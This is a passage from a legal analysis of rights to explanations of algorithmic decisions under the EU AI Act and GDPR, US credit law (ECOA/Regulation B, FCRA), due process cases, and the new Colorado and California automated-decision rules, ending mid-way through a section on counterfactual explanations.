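The other two laws take precedence over Article 86, so it is likely to matter most in hiring, where a recruiter often takes part in the decision and there is no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive.

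### When the duties begin to apply

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for these systems. Those sections contain the classification rules in Article 6 and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26. Lawmakers said they postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

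The amendments did not change the application date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. They change no articles between Article 77 and Article 95, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 contains no separate date for Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates.

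On a literal reading, Article 86 already applies. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its start date, while the same site's *Article 13* gives December 2027 for the provider's duties under Annex III. Lawmakers postponed those duties but not Article 86. Their reasons for delay also apply less to Article 86, since an employer does not need a technical standard to tell a candidate why it rejected her.

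However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2) makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. Until Article 6(2) applies, none of them has that status, so the right to an explanation does not cover them. The European Commission's draft guidelines indirectly support this reading by stating that the Omnibus postpones Article 6(2) "and the corresponding obligations" to 2 December 2027. The passage does not name Article 86, and the Commission wrote it before the final adoption of the Omnibus.

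The transitional rule in Article 111(2) strengthens the case for the later date. If a high-risk system is already in use when Chapter III begins to apply, the rule exempts its operators, including deployers, from everything in the Act except the prohibited practices in Article 5, unless the system's design later changes significantly. A system that rejects a candidate before December 2027 will already be in use by then. So even if the literal reading is correct and the system already counts as high-risk, the employer could claim the exemption. A court might limit the exemption to product requirements, because the recital explaining it is mainly about placing systems on the market. That would preserve the literal reading, but it would require a good deal of interpretation.

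The later date is therefore the better reading, though this will stay uncertain until a court or the Commission addresses the point. Business guidance is of little help. FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), from Luxembourg's industry federation, lists the obligations that began on 2 August 2026 and does not include Article 86. An applicant rejected today could cite the article in a letter to the employer, but she would do better to base her request on the GDPR wherever she can.

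Even once Article 86 applies, enforcement could be uneven. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26 but leaves penalties for breaches of Article 86 to national law. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act in each country, received their powers on 2 August 2026. Most member states were not on track to set them up by then, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Private claims are another possibility, and the Austrian Sozialministerium's legal opinion *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten Art. 86 KI-VO* discusses damages under the GDPR and claims against the provider.

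### What counts as clear and meaningful

Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but doesn't define "clear" or "meaningful". It sets no deadline for the answer, whereas the GDPR usually allows one month, and it doesn't specify how much detail the deployer must give. Górski finds the same problem in the Consumer Credit Directive's reference to the "logic" of the processing. A lender could read "logic" as anything from the fact that it used AI to a full set of formulas.

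Recital 171 offers some help by stating that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A list of how much each factor counted can fail to do this even if it is accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with the point that such a list is not a meaningful explanation if the person cannot use it to contest or correct anything. For example, telling a candidate that "experience" accounted for 40 percent of her low ranking would not reveal that the tool had misread her CV and missed a job.

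Górski wants companies to give a justification instead of a technical explanation. A judge has to set out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe what went on in her brain while she was deciding the case. If she relied on an expert, she cannot simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a score. He cites research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of texts that had been marked to show which passages most influenced an AI's classification.

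This would be easier to read, but a bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why the model gave a low score. An applicant might then spend months disproving the stated reason and be refused again for the real one. Under the GDPR, the Court of Justice guards against this by requiring controllers to explain what they "actually applied". A justification under Article 86 would need a similar link to the model.

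Harmonised standards will not settle the question. These are technical standards that the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the Act. As of July 2026, the standards committee still needed time to publish the AI Act standards, according to Data Protection Report. The transparency standard will also have to deal with a gap in the research. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* cites earlier work that found no standard framework for evaluating explanations and found that the explanations themselves could be unstable.

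A provider could follow a finished standard to comply with Article 13, but the resulting presumption of conformity does not extend to Article 86. The Commission must also write guidelines on high-risk duties, which cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 but not Article 86. Unless the Commission goes further, deployers will have to use court rulings to work out what counts as a clear and meaningful explanation. The most useful ruling for now is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerns the GDPR.

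## What US federal law requires to be explained

No US federal law gives people a general right to an explanation of decisions made with AI. The strongest duty is on lenders, which must give their reasons for refusing credit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), whether a loan officer, a short formula or a neural network made the decision. No federal law generally requires private employers to tell job applicants why they were rejected. An employer sued for discrimination will usually have to offer a reason, but the applicant needs a lawyer by that stage. People who lose a job or a benefit because of a government body's algorithm can sometimes rely on the Constitution.

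### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, age and other grounds in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Section 1002.9 requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to give the applicant an adverse action notice with its reasons. Having to state reasons makes discrimination harder for lenders to hide, and the applicant learns what to correct or improve.

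The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender that refuses credit can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 days to answer. Business borrowers also have rights under ECOA, though the rules are looser for larger firms.

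A lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by involving a loan officer, though it sometimes can under the GDPR. When a lender uses both a score and human judgment, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. If her score falls between pass and fail and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Where a person decides, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed. Some banks now give their loan officers AI-drafted memos, and an officer who reads only the memo can honestly take the reasons from it. Those reasons may leave out whatever led the AI to present the applicant unfavourably.

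The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. According to the commentary, there is no fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that seems unrelated to repaying a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car. The lender also cannot just cite its "internal standards or policies", as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule, or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, because both answers are too vague under Regulation B.

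But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. An American applicant therefore gets a less detailed explanation than the GDPR requires, but she usually gets it sooner, and without having to know that an algorithm was involved.

### What the notice would tell the applicant

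Suppose an American lender had used version 1 of the small credit model, with dollars in place of euros. The applicant scored 7 points against a pass mark of 10. The lender could choose its reasons for refusing her by either of two methods the commentary permits. It can compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest short are the principal reasons. The averages below are invented.

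| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Years at address | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The applicant's main problem is the missed payment when she is compared with applicants who just passed, and her income when she is compared with all applicants. Both answers comply with Regulation B, but the first would lead her to check her payment record and the second to look for better-paid work. The commentary also allows any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of either comparison.

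A lender using the first method could write: "We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons are a missed payment on a previous debt and the amount of your income." The notice would also need the lender's name and address, a statement that ECOA prohibits discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that supervises the lender. ECOA would not require the lender to disclose her score of 7, the weights or the pass mark, or to tell her that she would have passed without the missed payment. The Court of Justice suggested that last kind of explanation, a counterfactual, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

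The CFPB's sample form lists "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a reason for denial, but version 1 doesn't use the amount requested. A lender that ticked that box would misdescribe the model and might lead the applicant to reapply for a smaller loan, which version 1 would also reject.

The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the lender has to take them from the model version used to refuse her. The 30-day deadline makes this easier than in the EU, where a request can arrive long after the decision. But if the lender only tells her that she may ask for reasons, its answer might not be due until almost four months after she applied. A lender that updates its model every month could have replaced version 1 several times by then. The lender would be safer working out the reasons at the time of the decision and storing them with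 the application. It would also need to recalculate the averages for each new version, since the old ones reflect the old weights.

Version 1 gives points for each factor, so the comparison is simple arithmetic. An opaque model may not provide these points, in which case the lender has to rely on computed reasons.

### Key factors in a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second duty when a decision is based wholly or partly on a report from a credit agency or similar company. The lender must name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the missed payment in the example came from such a report, she would know where to have it corrected.

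If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Federal law defines these factors as all the relevant elements that hurt the person's score, in order of importance, according to a footnote in a CFPB circular (2024). The list is generally limited to four factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit was a key factor.

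The key factors behind an applicant's credit score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing her, which ECOA requires it to give. For example, an agency may have lowered her score because of high credit card balances, while the lender refused her because of her income. Under the commentary, lenders therefore cannot substitute the key factors for their own reasons. Receiving both is useful to a borrower because she learns something about how the agency calculated her score and how the lender made its decision.

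FCRA also applies to employers, landlords and insurers. Before rejecting someone because of a background report, an employer must give them a copy and a chance to correct it. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB argued that these rules could cover algorithmic scores that outside companies produce about workers, but it has since withdrawn the circular. If an employer builds its own tool and uses only what applicants submit, FCRA generally does not apply, and federal law may not require the employer to explain a rejection.

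### The circulars on complex models

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons, even when a model is too complicated to explain. It warned in a footnote that computed reasons only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them.

In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the Bureau said that a lender breaks the law by ticking the closest reason on the sample form if that reason is inaccurate. It also gave examples of reasons it would consider too vague. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well, and the lender should tell him something like the type of shop or goods that counted against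 him. The Federal Trade Commission alleged a similar practice in 2008, when it accused the card company CompuCredit of cutting credit lines partly because customers had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents that the Bureau, under new leadership, withdrew on 12 May 2025. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gives three reasons for all the withdrawals: the Bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, and it did not think companies' reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. The notice contains no specific criticism of either circular and says the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" while the review continues.

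The withdrawal changed the law very little. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and most of their content came from Regulation B and its commentary, which remain in force. For example, the rule against ticking the closest reason is in the notes to the sample forms. Neither the regulation nor the commentary exempts complex models. The withdrawal did remove the Bureau's explicit backing for validating computed reasons, along with its examples about professions and shopping habits. A lender could now dispute these points more easily, although the duty to be specific and accurate still supports them.

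Enforcement may have changed more than the law. The Bureau shares its powers with other federal regulators and the states, and applicants can sue lenders under ECOA. But private lawsuits are a poor substitute for inspections, because an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has little cause to suspect it. An examiner with access to the lender's model could compare many notices with the decisions behind them.

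### What the 2026 rule changed

The Bureau also made three main changes to Regulation B itself in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July.

The most important change concerns disparate impact, meaning discrimination through a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate business justification. Regulation B had recognised such claims since 1977, but the amended text states that ECOA does not provide for them. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that lenders may still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state laws.

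The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers only statements directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and only if the lender knows or should know that the statement would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. A bank's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement by itself. The third change restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, and must meet stricter conditions if they use other protected characteristics.

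Lenders must still give reasons under the rule. It does not amend section 1002.9, and its revised commentary confirms that a lender must notify applicants it rejects for a special credit programme. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, which strongly opposes the rule, also counts adverse action notices among the provisions left unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others are challenging the rule in a federal court in Washington, but the duty to give reasons should remain whichever side wins.

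However, the rule may make even accurate reasons less useful for contesting a decision. Suppose version 1 refuses many recent immigrants because they have not lived at their addresses for long, and the lender gives "length of residence" as the reason. Before July 2026, an applicant could have cited Regulation B to argue that this factor disproportionately harmed people of her national origin. Now she would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate or persuade a court that the Bureau has misread ECOA.

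Under the commentary that the Bureau republished with the rule, a lender that uses age as a predictive factor in a credit scoring system must revalidate the system often enough to keep it statistically sound, and adjust it if its predictions get worse. Regulation B can therefore require a lender to update its model, and section 1002.9 requires the lender to give accurate reasons for the decisions of each version.

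### Secret algorithms and due process

When a government body makes the decision, the Constitution may require an explanation. The Fourteenth Amendment prohibits states from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. A permanent public job or an existing welfare benefit can count as property, but most job applicants and people seeking a discretionary grant have no protected property interest.

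The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), applied these principles to an algorithm that rated Houston's schoolteachers. The software, called EVAAS, compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the state average. In 2012 the school district made low EVAAS scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal.

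The software company, SAS, kept the code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores it received. The district conceded that no teacher could reproduce her own score with the information available to her. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that meant rerunning the whole analysis, which was expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

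Earlier rulings required that a teacher facing dismissal be told the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. The judge found ample evidence for the claim that Houston had not done this, and he let the claim go to trial. He dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He also did not order SAS to reveal its code. In his view, a public body that cannot provide due process while keeping an algorithm secret should stop using it for such decisions, which would let the company keep its secrets.

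The case settled before trial. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. Education Week (2017) counted the lawsuit among more than a dozen that teachers' unions had brought nationwide at about the same time. The opinion does not bind other courts because it is a pre-trial ruling by one trial court. Its standard is still demanding, because a list of the main reasons for a low score would not have let a teacher check whether SAS had calculated it correctly. If a self-evolving system had produced the score, she would also need a snapshot of the system as it was when it rated her.

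Courts have reached different results in other settings. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho found that the state violated due process by using a flawed formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and not properly explaining the results. That year, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that a judge could consider a secret risk score in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Human involvement may therefore weaken a due process claim.

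### Federal agencies' own use of AI

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which predates AI, a federal agency that denies a written application in a proceeding must generally give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". This duty applies regardless of how the agency reached its decision, but the statement need not describe a model's calculation. An agency could comply by naming the eligibility condition that the applicant failed to meet.

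The White House's Office of Management and Budget set separate rules for agencies' use of AI in Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The rules do not cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards.

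The memorandum does not include a right to an explanation. It also drops a safeguard in the 2024 memorandum it replaced, which required agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them. People who do not know that an agency used AI can still appeal, but they are less likely to ask whether the system had the right data. People affected by a decision probably could not sue to enforce the memorandum, because it is an instruction to agencies. They would do better to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act or, if they have a protected interest, on due process.

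## What Colorado and California require, and the dispute over state AI laws

Colorado and California will come closer than federal law to making private employers explain rejections to job applicants. Companies must comply with both states' new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Colorado's rules can apply even if a person makes the final decision, while California's apply only if no person takes a real part in it. The federal government wants to stop states from regulating AI in this way, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued Colorado over an earlier version of its law.

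### Colorado's first AI Act and its replacement

Colorado became the first US state with a comprehensive AI law on 17 May 2024, when Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 (GLACIS, 2026). The Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that used such a system to turn someone down would also have had to state its principal reasons and how far the system had contributed to the decision.

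Many technology companies warned that the Act would drive firms away from Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The legislature postponed the Act to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new Act drops the duty of reasonable care and, according to Davis Polk, mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures. It also drops the requirement that deployers state their principal reasons, though the Attorney General has since tried to restore that duty through his rules.

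### When a system "materially influences" a decision

The duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) apply to "consequential" decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. For the duties to apply, the system must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the Act) and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

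A deployer therefore cannot avoid the Act's requirements just by having a person make the final choice. In the earlier recruitment example, the tool's ranking determined whether anyone read the 212th candidate's application, so it materially influenced her rejection. A candidate ranked 30th, whose application the recruiter read and rejected, is a harder case because the ranking may not have affected the decision.

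The Act excludes fraud prevention, and most health care providers and many insurers have separate provisions. It also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such use. Another exclusion covers tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a human reviewer, but it does not apply if the system also produces a recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed to define such an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". Under that definition, if an AI-drafted memo of the kind some loan officers now read described a borrower as overstretched, it could bring the bank's decision under the Act.

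### What the affected person receives

A deployer must notify people before it uses the system on them. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside an online application form, is enough.

If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to give the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it. The deployer must do this without being asked, whereas under Article 15 of the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act the person has to ask. She can then request the system's name, its version number "if applicable", its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. A lender that used version 1 of the small credit model to refuse someone would have to name version 1, even if it had since moved to version 2. The version number would show which formula the explanation has to come from, though it would not explain the refusal. It is less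 useful for an assistant that accumulates memory, because the number could stay the same from March to June while the assistant's rankings changed.

The affected person can have factual errors in her data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects thousands of applicants may argue that reviewing each rejection is not commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The deployer must also give the reviewer enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. The Act does not give the affected person a right to the same information, so she may have to persuade the reviewer without knowing those factors.

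Lenders can combine Colorado's disclosures with the adverse action notice they already send under federal law, so a refused borrower would get the reasons required by Regulation B and the information about the system in one notice. Deployers may withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the person when they do.

### Telling deployers about updates

Developers, the Act's term for providers, must notify deployers of any "material update" within a reasonable time, though not necessarily before the update. An update is material if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to materially affect the system's outputs in a way relevant to its intended use. The definition includes changes to model parameters and default settings. A developer can publish the details in release notes as long as it alerts each deployer directly.

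This works for a vendor that replaces the model in a hiring tool, but it works poorly for a self-evolving system, which may change slightly with every case and never have a release to announce. The developer may not know what the system has learned at a particular employer.

Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep the records they need to demonstrate compliance for at least three years, whereas the EU's AI Act may allow deployers to delete logs after six months. Colorado's records may include version identifiers and changelogs, but its law doesn't explicitly require a snapshot of the system. A deployer might therefore be able to prove which version it used without being able to run it again.

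### The Attorney General's rules

The Act gives Attorney General Phil Weiser until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the disclosures and on people's rights. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the office adopted the final rules on 19 November.

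The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would bring back the duty to state principal reasons. As under Regulation B, a deployer could not just cite its internal policies, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If the deployer relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If the system inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from her job history and location, the employer would have to tell her.

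Under the same draft, a deployer violates the Act if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision or cannot accurately state the principal reasons for it. This would rule out the defence that a system is too complex, or has changed too much, to explain.

Weiser's office revised and renumbered its draft rules in October, so the August draft is better evidence of what the office wanted than of the final rules. A company could also argue that a duty to give reasons goes beyond the Act, which mentions only the system's role. The office could reply that the legislature wanted the rules to ensure "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions".

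Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the October draft, asked for reasons specific to each decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* explains that an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or question how the employer applied the requirement. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations also called for stronger rules.

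Business groups were more concerned about the definition of material influence. The August notice offered two versions. Under the first, an output would count unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it might not count if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. The office chose the second. Crenshaw (2026) welcomes that choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. An employer whose recruiters study each application closely can therefore argue that its decisions fall outside the Act.

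However, the employer has to prove that a score or ranking did not materially influence the decision. Under the adopted Rule 6.2, which Staney quotes, a score or ranking is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. To rebut the presumption, Staney writes, an employer needs evidence about the recruiter's power to overrule the tool, the time available for the review and the other material the recruiter considered.

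In the October draft, the presumption also required the output to be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption. That is true, but the presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. The employer knows how its recruiter worked and the rejected candidate does not, so it makes sense to ask the employer.

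Crenshaw also opposed a provision that would let people obtain their final score or rank on request, because they might use it to work out how a proprietary model operates. A single score reveals little about a model, though someone who could submit many test applications might learn more.

### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. If the Attorney General thinks a company can cure a violation, the company must get notice and 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. Affected people cannot sue under the Act over a missing or false explanation, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing laws. The court would then divide the fault between developer and deployer. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the Act also voids contract terms that would shield either of them from liability for its own discrimination.

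The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the office could hardly pursue more than the most serious violations. According to Crenshaw, it has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency issued its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. They cover only businesses that meet at least one threshold. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the thresholds as annual revenue above about $28 million, personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado's law has no minimum size and covers nonprofits.

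California's rules apply to "significant" decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. Unlike Colorado's, they leave out insurance and public benefits. They matter less for lending than this list suggests, because the CCPA exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Hiring is likely to be one of the main areas where they apply.

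The system must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the one in the EU's 2018 guidelines on the GDPR.

California's rules would cover the candidate ranked 212th, since nobody read her application. They would probably not cover the candidate ranked 30th if the recruiter understood the ranking, considered her application properly and was free to choose her. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) cited California's higher threshold when it urged Colorado to raise its own. Colorado's final rules apply similar criteria to the human reviewer, but they start from the presumption that the system mattered.

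Before using a covered system, a business in California must give people a more detailed notice than Colorado requires. The notice must describe which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output the system produces, how the business uses that output and what part a human plays. It must also explain people's rights, including any right to opt out, and how the business would make a decision about someone who opted out.

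A person can then ask how the system processed her information to produce its output. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the answer covers the system's purpose, its parameters, the specific output about her, the outcome, and how the business used the output and will use it in future decisions. The candidate in 212th place could learn that the tool had compared her four years of experience with a preferred five, and that the employer had used its ranking to choose which applications to read. The regulations protect trade secrets, so she might not learn how much weight the tool gave to experience.

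The business must also let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Hiring and admissions decisions are exempt from this requirement if the system only assesses a person's ability to perform, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception applies to systems that allocate work or set pay. Neither exception removes the right to an explanation, so a rejected candidate may be able to find out what the tool got wrong but have no right under these rules to have the decision reconsidered.

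### How the state duties compare with the EU's

| | Colorado | California | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company give reasons for this decision? | The Act requires only the system's role; the August draft rules added the principal reasons | It must explain how the system produced its output and how it used that output | It must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | It must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
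| Does a human in the loop remove the duty? | Only if the output did not materially influence the decision | Yes, if the involvement is genuine | Often, but not if the human draws strongly on an automated score | No |
| Who can enforce it? | The Attorney General | The privacy agency and the Attorney General | Data protection authorities and the affected person | National authorities; private claims are uncertain |

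The last row could matter as much as the first. Under the CCPA, individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, so nobody in either state could bring a case like CK's in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* under these rules. A state attorney general seems unlikely to pursue one person's explanation for as long as CK did. Colorado's and California's rules may therefore work best when many people receive the same bad explanation, since that is more likely to attract an enforcement agency's attention.

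### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI sued in April 2026, shortly before Colorado replaced the 2024 Act. It argued mainly that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination violated the First Amendment, because it would force xAI to change what its model Grok tells users. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by restricting practices with unintended unequal effects while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's best answer to the free speech claim is that the Act regulated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not the opinions a model expresses.

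The replacement Act removes the duty that both arguments attacked and relies mainly on disclosures, which are easier to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own services, as long as the requirement was not unduly burdensome. A company challenging the Act might cite a 2024 appeals court ruling that blocked part of a California law requiring social media platforms to report how they define terms such as hate speech. But a company that tells a candidate she had too little experience does not take a position on a controversial subject, and US lenders have had to give comparable reasons since the 1970s.

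Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the lawsuit could still delay the new Act. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing and enforcement was on hold. The pause avoided a problem caused by the gap between the 2024 Act's start date and its repeal. The 2024 Act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but the new Act repeals it only from 1 January 2027. Commentators generally treat the 2024 Act as never having taken effect, but on a literal reading it may have been in force for those six months. Colorado has continued preparing for the new Act. The state adopted its rules on 19 November, and the next day Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

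### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could displace both states' rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name, claiming that it might force models to produce false results.

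The administration argues that fifty different sets of rules burden interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. It also argues that state laws requiring a model to alter truthful output conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Opponents reply that a president cannot override state law by executive order, because that power belongs to Congress and to agencies acting within the authority Congress gave them. The Supreme Court made the commerce argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California law on pork sold in the state, even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere.

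The states have the stronger case on explanations. An employer can tell a candidate why it rejected her without changing the model's output, so the argument about deception barely applies. The threat to funding may be more effective, because a state could weaken its law to keep the money even if no court had ruled against it.

None of this had displaced the Colorado or California rules by late November 2026, when both were still due to apply from 1 January 2027. If Congress passed a moratorium, lenders would still have to give reasons under Regulation B. Rejected job applicants would lose more, because federal law has no general requirement that employers give them reasons.

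## Four views on whether the duties can be met when systems change

A lender that receives a GDPR request in June may have to explain a refusal from January, made by a model it has since replaced. Lawyers, computer scientists and business groups disagree about whether companies can do this and whether the law should require it. One view is that a company need only explain the version that made the decision. A second is that companies should stop using opaque models for serious decisions, a third is that the law should govern how companies test and update their systems, and a fourth is that the duties should be lighter altogether. The best-known arguments for the first three views date from 2017 and 2018, when a changing system usually meant a model that people retrained from time to time, so they fit credit scoring better than agents that rewrite their own memory.

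### Explaining the version that made the decision

One view is that companies can comply because the law requires little. An affected person wants the reasons for one past decision, and later updates to the system cannot change those reasons. She needs to know which facts about her led to the result, so that she can correct or change them, but she doesn't need to know how the model works internally. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argues that a counterfactual explanation gives her this information even if nobody can follow the model's calculation.

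The paper's method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the result she wants. "Smallest" needs a definition, because a euro of income and a year at an address are not comparable. One measure the paper uses divides each change by the factor's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adds up the results:

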